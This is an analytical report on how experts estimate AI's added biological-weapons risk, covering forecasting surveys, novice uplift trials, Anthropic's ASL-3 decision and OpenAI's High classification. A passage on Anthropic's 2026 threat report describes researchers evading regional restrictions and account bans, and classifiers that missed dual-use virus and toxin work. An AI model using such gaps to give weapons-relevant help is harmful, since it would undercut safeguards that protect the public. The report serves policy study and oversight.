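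The virologists were wrong mostly about novices rather than AI. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with the internet alone, and AI to raise that share by only about a third. The superforecasters expected far fewer successes, but they expected AI to double them. The virologists' high estimate for novices fits Ouagrham-Gormley's experience that weapons scientists called a project easy until she asked them to go through it stage by stage, though it is surprising if one expects laboratory scientists to be the most likely to insist that the work is hard.

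The trial also shows that the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many AI users would succeed, but less clearly wrong about how much AI helps. If 27 percent of novices could truly succeed with AI, four or fewer successes among 77 people would be almost impossible. If 12 percent could truly succeed with the internet alone, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles the success rate, since the confidence interval for the risk ratio ran up to 2.62.

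Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Respondents lowered their estimates of novices' chances of making a virus from start to finish by much more than this. They accepted that novices with AI were less capable than they had thought, but many did not think this changed the risk of an outbreak much. These views are consistent if they worry mainly about accidents, states or trained biologists.

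The second round of forecasts was also much closer together. The trial may not fully explain this, because respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results. Some may have moved toward the middle because they learned something, and others because they did not want to be far from everyone else.

### Did the experts mean what they said about the test?

Active Site first approached the institute about the 2026 study in August 2025. By the study's first survey, o3 had already met the condition under which the earlier experts had put the risk at 1.5 percent. But the new median for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the new question counted more kinds of outbreak.

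The respondents were not the same people, so the results don't show that individual experts departed from their earlier conditional forecasts. The new group included more superforecasters, but this explains little of the difference, because superforecasters in the earlier study gave about the same conditional answers as experts. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score, and others may have assumed that companies would add safeguards.

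Alternatively, the earlier experts may have treated the test as a stand-in for an AI that could guide someone through the work. When a model passed without any sign that it could do this, there was less reason to expect the danger they had imagined. If so, 1.5 percent was a forecast about a much more useful AI than o3. Either way, the repeated 0.3 percent is a good reason not to treat 1.5 percent as the experts' estimate of today's risk.

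In the 2026 study, forecasters answered a conditional question more closely tied to laboratory work. They estimated the risk of a large outbreak given possible results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast rose to 0.7 percent if 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5 percent without it, and to 1.3 percent if half succeeded. In each of the three groups, forecasts of the risk rose with the assumed success rate.

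This is fairly good evidence that, if AI clearly helped novices in the lab, a typical member of each group would agree that it raises the risk at all. It doesn't show how many think AI raises the risk now, or whether anyone would still have put the increase at zero.

Respondents did not expect such help soon. After they learned the results, their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2030 ran from 8 to 15 percent. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have beaten most forecasters' near-term expectations, and wonder whether the same will happen here. SecureBio and RAND found in their reanalysis that 2026 models no longer gave several pieces of bad advice that had misled participants, which gives some reason to think AI will beat expectations here too.

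### What the 200-fold range covers

In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. The middle half of the forecasts therefore covers a 200-fold range.

The 200-fold difference doesn't measure disagreement about AI alone, because the question covered every human-caused outbreak, including one that began with an accidental laboratory leak. Respondents who agreed about AI could still disagree about how often laboratories have accidents, how well governments contain outbreaks or what states might do.

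One forecaster might put the total risk at 1 percent, with 0.9 for accidents and 0.1 for attacks, while another puts it at 0.005 percent, with 0.0045 for accidents and 0.0005 for attacks. If both believe that a new AI model will double the chance of an attack, they agree about AI's proportional effect and each raises the total by a tenth, but their forecasts are still 200 times apart. The first forecaster thinks AI adds far more risk in absolute terms, but only because her estimates were already higher before she considered AI.

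A rough calculation with the study's medians suggests that about two-thirds of the original 0.3 percent forecast didn't depend on how well novices perform in the lab. If 0.1 of the 0.3 rises in proportion to novices' success and the other 0.2 stays fixed, the total reaches 0.7 percent when novices become five times as successful, which matches respondents' answer. It reaches 1.2 percent when they become ten times as successful, close to the 1.3 that respondents gave. Medians from different questions need not fit together like this, and some of the fixed part could still involve AI that helps experts.

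Disagreement about the trial does not explain the range either. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate for a large outbreak was 0.18 percent, a bit lower than the whole sample's, but the middle half of their answers still ran from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a more than 70-fold difference. Apparently, people can be similarly good at judging what novices can do in a laboratory and still hold very different views about outbreaks.

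The gap between experts and superforecasters also predates most of the argument about chatbots. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by the end of 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports estimates of 1.22 percent for biosecurity experts, of whom there were only 14, and 0.25 percent for superforecasters, or about 0.18 and 0.04 percent a year.

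The two groups were further apart on more extreme outcomes. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the experts' median for human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1 percent, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01 percent. The experts also expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000.

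### Righetti's model

Righetti lists the assumptions behind his estimate, which makes it easier to examine than a survey answer. In his scenario, AI enables a further 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and helps them plan. Without new safeguards, this raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent.

Righetti gives a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent for the chance without this AI and 0.15 to 13 percent for the chance with it. The ranges overlap a lot, but in the model this does not imply that AI could make no difference, because much of the uncertainty is about factors that affect both estimates, such as how many capable people would try to cause an epidemic in a given year. Righetti guesses that 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try, and a lower rate for everyone else. If all of these guesses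 were ten times too high, both estimates would shrink tenfold, and AI would still multiply the risk by about seven.

In the model behind the sevenfold figure, AI increases the number of people who could engineer a virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises less because most of the newcomers have no doctorate, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try. If they were as likely to try as people with doctorates, the risk would rise more.

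The model also assumes that AI makes people more capable, so it cannot be evidence that AI does so. Active Site's trial did not find a gain close to 10 points on the core tasks, although a newer AI model might produce one. Righetti considers the estimate a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI this capable, because he leaves out states and larger groups.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 percent without the AI and 0.6 percent with it. Seeing his analysis may have pulled their answers toward his.

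The table compares these estimates. The events and conditions differ, so only the last column allows even a loose comparison.

| Who estimated | Event | Before the condition | Condition | After the condition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 5 times |
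| The same experts | The same | 0.3% | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | About 4 times |
| The same experts | The same | 0.3% | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | About 1.3 times |
| Respondents surveyed by Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 25% of novices succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.7% | About 2 times |
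| Righetti | Epidemic caused by at most five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.0% | About 7 times |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | The same | 0.6% | 6 times |

Without safeguards, the estimated increases run from about two to seven times, which is much narrower than the 200-fold range. This is partly because the table compares the middle estimate of each group, while the 200-fold range compares individuals. Individuals may disagree much more about AI's effect than the table shows. The estimates also assume demanding conditions, so someone can believe that AI would multiply the risk by five if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, and still believe it adds almost nothing today.

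### Who were the 70 percent?

The 70 percent figure from the survey by Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues seems to show much more agreement. According to Bettelheim and Owens, 70 percent of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of bioweapons or soon will.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that only 25 of the survey's 111 respondents completed the optional section on chemical and biological weapons, which included this question. Most of the 25 were specialists in such weapons. Of those who answered, 33 percent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk, and 37 percent expected it to within two to three years. Twelve percent thought it was unlikely ever to do so, and the rest gave other answers.

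Those percentages represent only about eight, nine, three and four people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of specialists, the true share for the 70 percent result could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly nine in ten.

The three people who answered "unlikely to ever" come closest to denying that AI raises the risk at all. But the question was about a meaningful increase, so someone who expects AI to raise the risk by 1 percent could reasonably choose the same answer. The eight who saw a meaningful increase already had to decide for themselves what "meaningfully" meant, too.

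Respondents agreed less on other questions in the same section. When asked whether AI favors attackers or defenders in biological and chemical weapons, 52 percent said attackers, 24 percent saw a rough balance, 12 percent said defenders and 12 percent were unsure. Over a third of this small group therefore thought AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, which is a possible reason to reject the claim that AI raises the risk at all.

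In their written comments, respondents mostly accepted that AI can design pathogens, but they disagreed about whether this creates a practical danger. One called such designs "neat and exciting and scary" but much less important than being able to grow, store and spread the pathogen. Respondents also disagreed about whether small groups or state programs were the bigger threat.

Melissa Hopkins, a contributor from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought that biologists agree less about the risk than the security community does. In the Institute for Security and Technology's account of the survey's launch event, she put the split at 70 percent who already see an increase and 33 percent who expect one within two to three years. These figures add up to more than 100 percent and overstate the agreement that the risk has already increased. Her impression of biologists may still be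 right, since she also based it on conversations with them.

### How respondents come to be in a survey

People who answer surveys about AI and biological weapons are likely to care about the subject. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. All respondents were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about risks from advanced AI, supported the survey.

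The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a wider range of experts. Its 46 participants included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, and people from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. But 38 of them reported expertise in biosecurity, and only eight reported expertise in laboratory biology alone. If biologists outside the biosecurity field are more skeptical, a study with so few of them is unlikely to detect the difference.

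The results may also be skewed by who declines to take part. A biologist who thinks the topic is overblown may not want to spend hours on it, and an official who knows about classified cases may decline because they cannot discuss them. It is hard to say how the missing answers would change the medians.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute co-authored both the 2026 forecasting study and the national security survey, and she helped Righetti run the survey for his report. Righetti also co-authored the Active Site trial. This overlap is not improper in a small field and probably improved the questions, but similar results may partly reflect shared methods and contacts.

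### Why the record cannot settle it

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, which takes a very long time with rare events. If a forecaster correctly gives each of a thousand independent events a 0.1 percent chance, on average one will happen.

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.005 percent. If 2028 passes without one, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 99.995 percent, so the result favors the second by a factor of only 1.01. After a hundred such years the factor would be about 2.7, which is weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ 200-fold. A single large outbreak would favor the first forecaster by a factor of 200, but only if investigators could establish that people had caused it.

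Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that checking forecasts of rare events like bioterrorism against the past provides little information. Larger probabilities are also hard to check when the question is rarely asked. Righetti also cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. A single outcome could not have shown whether that was a good estimate.

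Trials such as Active Site's offer faster feedback, because forecasters can learn within months whether they misjudged what people can do with AI. After that trial, most of those who changed their forecasts moved in the same direction. But a trial cannot measure how many people want to cause an epidemic or how often laboratories leak, and disagreement about these and similar questions may explain much of the 200-fold range.

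## Why did Anthropic apply ASL-3 protections without showing they were needed?

Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for any model that the company could not show to be safely below a certain level of ability. In May 2025 it could not show this for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, so it applied the ASL-3 protections without claiming that the model had reached that level. The decision is evidence that Anthropic took the possibility of a large increase in risk seriously, but it contains no estimate of how large the increase was.

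### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets several capability thresholds. The one that mattered for Claude Opus 4 was CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that cross it. Before Claude Opus 4, all of Anthropic's models had operated under a lower standard, ASL-2.

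To judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic imagines attackers with money and up to a year, but no specialized expertise. It compares what they could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. This baseline leaves out every AI model released since, so the comparison does not quite measure marginal risk. Anthropic fixed the baseline at 2023 to see how much risk the current generation of models creates. It admits the comparison is hard to make in practice.

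The policy also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2. Anthropic had to identify the most serious threats and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to test a version without safety training and leave a margin for improvements that other people might make after release. If it could not make this case, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold, but it still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

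Under such a rule, uncertainty is enough to trigger the safeguards, so the decision depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. Two companies with identical models could decide differently because one had a better way of showing that its model was harmless.

### What ASL-3 added

One half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, the limit gives the company time to notice a theft. The standard is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers, but not a government that targets Anthropic specifically.

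The other half limits what users can get from the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, separate language models that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's advisers had told it that most of the danger would come from help given in many exchanges over a long project, so it did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up. The company also began checking conversations afterward, offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses, and let vetted organizations apply for exemptions.

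### How Anthropic reached the decision

Before it finished testing Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model yet, Anthropic decided to launch it with ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It had earlier judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the ASL-3 threshold that ASL-2 protections were enough, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to have the ASL-3 protections ready before it needed them, and to start finding their flaws.

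Anthropic then had a more pressing reason to apply the protections, which came from its test results. Claude Opus 4 clearly did better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, improved less, and Anthropic kept it under ASL-2.

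Anthropic's announcement presents the decision as a choice, and notes that the policy allows the company to err on the side of caution. Anthropic did volunteer the protections before it had the results. But the policy required them once the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so the results left it with little choice.

### The novice planning trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial that Anthropic reported in the model's system card. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two outside firms. Deloitte, a consultancy with biosecurity specialists, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

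| Group | Average score | Score divided by control group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

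That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. Anthropic does not explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations among about nine people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. Other common interpretations give a wider interval. If the narrower interval is right, the model almost certainly helped people write better plans, but the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

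The ratio is also sensitive to how well the few people in the control group happened to do. If they had averaged 20 percent instead of 25, the same 63 percent would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the lower bar, while an average of 30 percent would have given 2.1.

The upper bar may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg point out that five times a control score of 25 percent is 125 percent, and that Anthropic did not say whether scores could go above 100. If they could not, even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control. Anthropic offered an alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gain was 75. In that case, the trial could have helped to rule out significant additional risk from Claude Opus 4, but no result could have met Anthropic's standard for showing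 it.

Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical mistake, with or without Claude. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude made substantially fewer of them, as did biologists with doctorates in the company's later trials. It presents this as an important update to RAND's 2023 red-team study, which had a similar design and found no significant difference. Better models may well explain much of the contrast, but Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards, whereas refusals had frustrated some of RAND's teams. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show how much the models themselves had improved.

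Other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% points to it | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the bar |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

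The 83 percent is above the upper bar, but only as the best of five attempts. The previous model had already beaten the experts on the troubleshooting questions, so that result did not show why the new model needed more protection. Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, which had scored 18, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models for three days, noted substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, along with mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

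The trial had faults, but Anthropic was the only one of seven developers with such a trial in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Human uplift trials*.

### Crossed, not crossed or not ruled out

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It lacked strong evidence that the model could significantly help novices, and it also lacked strong evidence that the model could not, so it did not conclude whether the threshold had been crossed.

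In the system card, Anthropic separates "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that a model is above one. Most of its tests were rule-out tests, because showing that a model is dangerous usually takes a difficult trial with human participants. If a rule-out test fails to clear a model, that doesn't prove the model is dangerous, because the test isn't hard enough to show that. As models improved, the most likely outcome was that Anthropic would become unable to show that a model was below the threshold well before it could show that one was above it.

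Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a higher threshold, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programs of states with moderate resources. For the lower threshold, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

### What the decision is evidence of

Two people could both refuse to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, even if one put the chance at 5 percent and the other at 60. Anthropic published no probability. In a footnote to its September 2025 post, it acknowledged that its staff debated the size of the risk, and even whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it. The post describes AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk.

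Anthropic's decision bears on whether AI raises the risk at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model triples the probability of a serious attack, and a 95 percent chance that it changes nothing. On average, that person should expect the model to raise the probability by 10 percent. To deny any increase, they would have to believe that something offsets it, such as better defenses. Anthropic's policy says there is "no clear reason to expect" an offsetting improvement in defense from a model that crosses the threshold. So it would be odd for the company to insist that the added risk is zero, although it could consistently think the added risk is tiny.

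The decision is better evidence of what Anthropic believed than of the actual risk. In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the tests that eight AI developers had published and concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified", because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and did not measure the physical obstacles well enough to dismiss it. A skeptic could accept this reasoning and still think the danger was probably small.

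Anthropic had little laboratory evidence either way. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which participants did basic laboratory work, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but there were only eight participants, and everyone did surprisingly well. The company took their success as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. That would make novices more dangerous in general, but it does not show that AI adds to the danger.

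Better evidence came later, from Active Site's much larger trial. Participants who could use Claude Opus 4 and other models did no better on the core tasks than those who had only the internet. If Anthropic had known this in May 2025, it could have argued more confidently that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. But it might still have been unable to rule out that the model had reached it, because the trial was too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate and lasted eight weeks, while attackers under the policy's threshold have up to a year.

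### OpenAI's version of the same decision

In 2024, OpenAI said that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. But in June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warned that upcoming models would probably reach the level of biological capability the company calls High. A model at this level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" and could not definitively predict misuse, but it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

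This was mainly a claim about timing. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach High. He worried more about people reproducing threats that experts already know well than about entirely new ones.

OpenAI first applied the High label a month later, to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that as a precaution it was treating the launch as High. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a public post quoted by Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not say for sure that the model was dangerous.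 OpenAI used almost the same wording when it treated gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, as High.

In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity organization NTI recommends practices for other developers to copy, including OpenAI's decision to classify ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided what to do without knowing whether their models were dangerous, so their labels are not two independent findings of danger. Safeguards are not a reliable guide to a company's beliefs either. OpenAI had already put early versions of its protections on o3, which it rated below High even though the model had matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test.

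### Did Anthropic change the rules to suit itself?

Anthropic revised its policy on May 14, 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 security must protect the model's weights, and the old version made an exception only for attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new version made an exception for attacks by all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Less than two months before the release, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Critics thought Anthropic was loosening its commitments as they came due.

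Anthropic replied that the CBRN-3 threshold concerns large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this threat did not require protection against such insiders. As for the tests, it argued that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. Its rules required the board to approve changes in consultation with an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company listed both changes in a public log.

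The criticism is fair as it applies to Anthropic's promises, because a commitment is worth less if the company that made it can relax it shortly before it applies, even by a proper procedure. But neither change altered the threshold for helping novices, so neither affected whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The changes did make ASL-3 easier to satisfy. The more a company gives up to guard against a danger, the better the evidence that it believes in the danger, so Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 became slightly weaker evidence of its belief.

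### The burden on biologists

Attackers and vaccine researchers would ask some of the same questions. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, and said it expected this to affect only a narrow range of requests.

Even an accurate filter can block mostly innocent people. If ten in a million conversations about biology are with people who want to make a weapon, a filter that catches all ten and wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the others will stop about 1,000 legitimate conversations, and roughly 99 percent of the people it blocks will have done nothing wrong. A company can block fewer innocent people by making the filter less sensitive, but then it may miss some of the ten. Heidecke told reporters that even an error rate of one in 100,000 would not be good enough.

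The burden has probably grown since 2025, because Anthropic has widened its limits. In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the company says its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so its safeguards were aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. For newer models, it says the evidence is "no longer certain". It launched the most prominent of them, Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on a wide range of biological research that could be used for good or harm.

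This applies the same reasoning as in May 2025 to more skilled people. It also burdens legitimate scientists more, because a filter aimed at experts has to interfere with advanced research that a filter aimed at novices can mostly leave alone.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by offering fuller access to users they have vetted. Anthropic now argues that such programs are the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities. OpenAI sponsors access to a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for trusted developers who work on defenses such as early detection and screening. These programs resolve the complaint for established laboratories with compliance offices, but they do much less for independent researchers or for scientists in countries where the companies do not offer their services.

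### From safety levels to risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy behind the ASL-3 decision with a comprehensive rewrite. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) is built around published risk reports and moves the safety levels to an appendix. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), these reports "quantify risk" across all its deployed models. In April, Anthropic authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the reports. In May, it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it had in mind.

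Anthropic could apply ASL-3 without estimating how much risk Claude Opus 4 added. The new approach is more demanding because a report that quantifies risk has to include some claim about the size of that risk, however uncertain. This gives critics a figure to dispute, instead of a statement that the company could not rule something out.

### The five cases of September 2026

The threat report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed no private company had publicly shared such evidence before. The users were working scientists who reached Claude despite its regional restrictions. In several cases they had links to state institutions. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm.

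In the first case, someone asked for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more harmful, and a classifier blocked the request. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the operator of the platform behind them returned within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the research. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on another virus with Claude. The safeguards limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that their help was mainly clerical. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

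The other two cases involved toxins, and the work went ahead with little interference. Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these users were trained researchers designing new molecules, mostly for what they said were medical purposes. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect an expert's intent.

Anthropic said it took the cases as evidence that states of concern support significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that people doing this research routinely evade the company's controls to use Claude. It did not take them as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

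The cases therefore show who wants to use these models and for what, which trials with volunteers cannot. They are poor evidence about biological uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have fared without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but a skilled virologist could have written one anyway. The cases also involve experts with institutional support, so they don't retrospectively justify the 2025 decision, which was about novices.

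Some readers took the report as a serious warning. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed it before publication, called its findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Others suspected it was an advertisement. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic kept making claims nobody could verify and that the media repeated them without question. A warning that a product could help build a weapon also signals to investors that the product is powerful, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that fall.

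The suspicion is reasonable, but Ho and Berg argue that developers also have a reason to underreport biological capabilities or test for them too little, because a bad result brings delays and extra safeguards. ASL-3 protections use computing power and annoy some paying customers. If Anthropic had only wanted to sound impressive, it could have announced that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it said only that it could not rule this out.

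The complaint about verification is harder to answer. Anthropic has not published the rubric for its novice trial, and it keeps some of its thresholds secret, though it shares its full assessments with outside testers. In the five cases, it named some of the viruses but not the institutions or countries. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because the details could help an attacker or endanger the scientists. But Ho and Berg point out that developers also leave out details that could hardly help anyone build a weapon, such as the highest possible score on a test. Publishing those details would let outsiders judge whether a model had come close to the threshold when Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed it.

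## When does disagreement about size change what should be done?

Disagreement about the size of the risk changes what should be done when one estimate is high enough to justify safeguards and another is not. Two people who agree that AI raises the risk of biological attack can then disagree about policy as much as if one of them denied any increase, because someone who thinks the increase is too small to bother with will act as if there were none.

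### An illustration with a break-even point

Suppose that an epidemic kills 100,000 people, and that safeguards remove half of the increase in risk that AI causes. Then

expected deaths averted per year = ½ × baseline × (multiplier − 1) × 100,000

where the baseline is the yearly chance of such an epidemic without AI, and the multiplier is how many times higher AI makes it. The baselines and multipliers below are similar to those that forecasters have given. The rest of the example is invented, including the cost. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, and that society will pay up to $10 million to prevent one death. The safeguards then break even at 100 expected deaths averted a year.

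| Yearly baseline | AI multiplies the risk by | Expected deaths averted a year | Worth $1 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.3% | 1.5 | 75 | No |
| 0.3% | 2 | 150 | Yes |
| 0.3% | 5 | 600 | Yes |
| 0.005% | 5 | 10 | No |
| 1% | 5 | 2,000 | Yes |

At a baseline risk of 0.3 percent, people should reject these safeguards if they think AI adds nothing to the risk or raises it by half, and accept them if they think AI doubles the risk or multiplies it by five. The first two groups disagree about whether AI raises the risk at all, and the last two only about how much, but neither disagreement changes what should be done.

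The widest split in the table is between two people who both think AI multiplies the risk by five. One starts from a baseline of 0.005 percent and the other from 1 percent, so the first expects the same safeguards to avert 10 deaths a year and the second expects 2,000. AI would have to multiply the risk by 41 for the safeguards to pay for themselves at the lower baseline, but only by 1.2 at the higher one.

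Which disagreements matter depends on the cost of the safeguards. At $50 million a year, they would break even at five deaths, and the only person in the table who would refuse them is the one who thinks AI adds nothing. The disagreement that mattered would then be about whether AI raises the risk at all. At $10 billion a year, only the person in the last row would pay for them.

Side effects can also change whether the safeguards are worth having. If they slowed medical research enough to cause 100 deaths a year, someone who thinks AI multiplies the 0.3 percent risk by five would still want them, but someone who thinks AI only doubles it would not, because the net gain before counting those deaths would be only 50 lives a year.

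AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which avoid this arithmetic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts them with risk thresholds, which limit the estimated risk itself. Nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to decide what safety measures are adequate. In theory, they are the better guide to when a company needs more safeguards. A company could also start from a tolerable level of risk and work out which model abilities would push the risk above it. The two people who disagree about the baseline might agree that a model had crossed a capability threshold. But one would think it added 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk and the other 4 points, so they would disagree about whether it exceeded a limit of 0.1 points.

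### Can a risk be small enough to ignore?

Philosophers call a risk *de minimis* if it is so small that a person can legitimately ignore it when making a decision. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) gives the example of someone who drives to the shops for a missing ingredient without considering the chance of causing a fatal accident.

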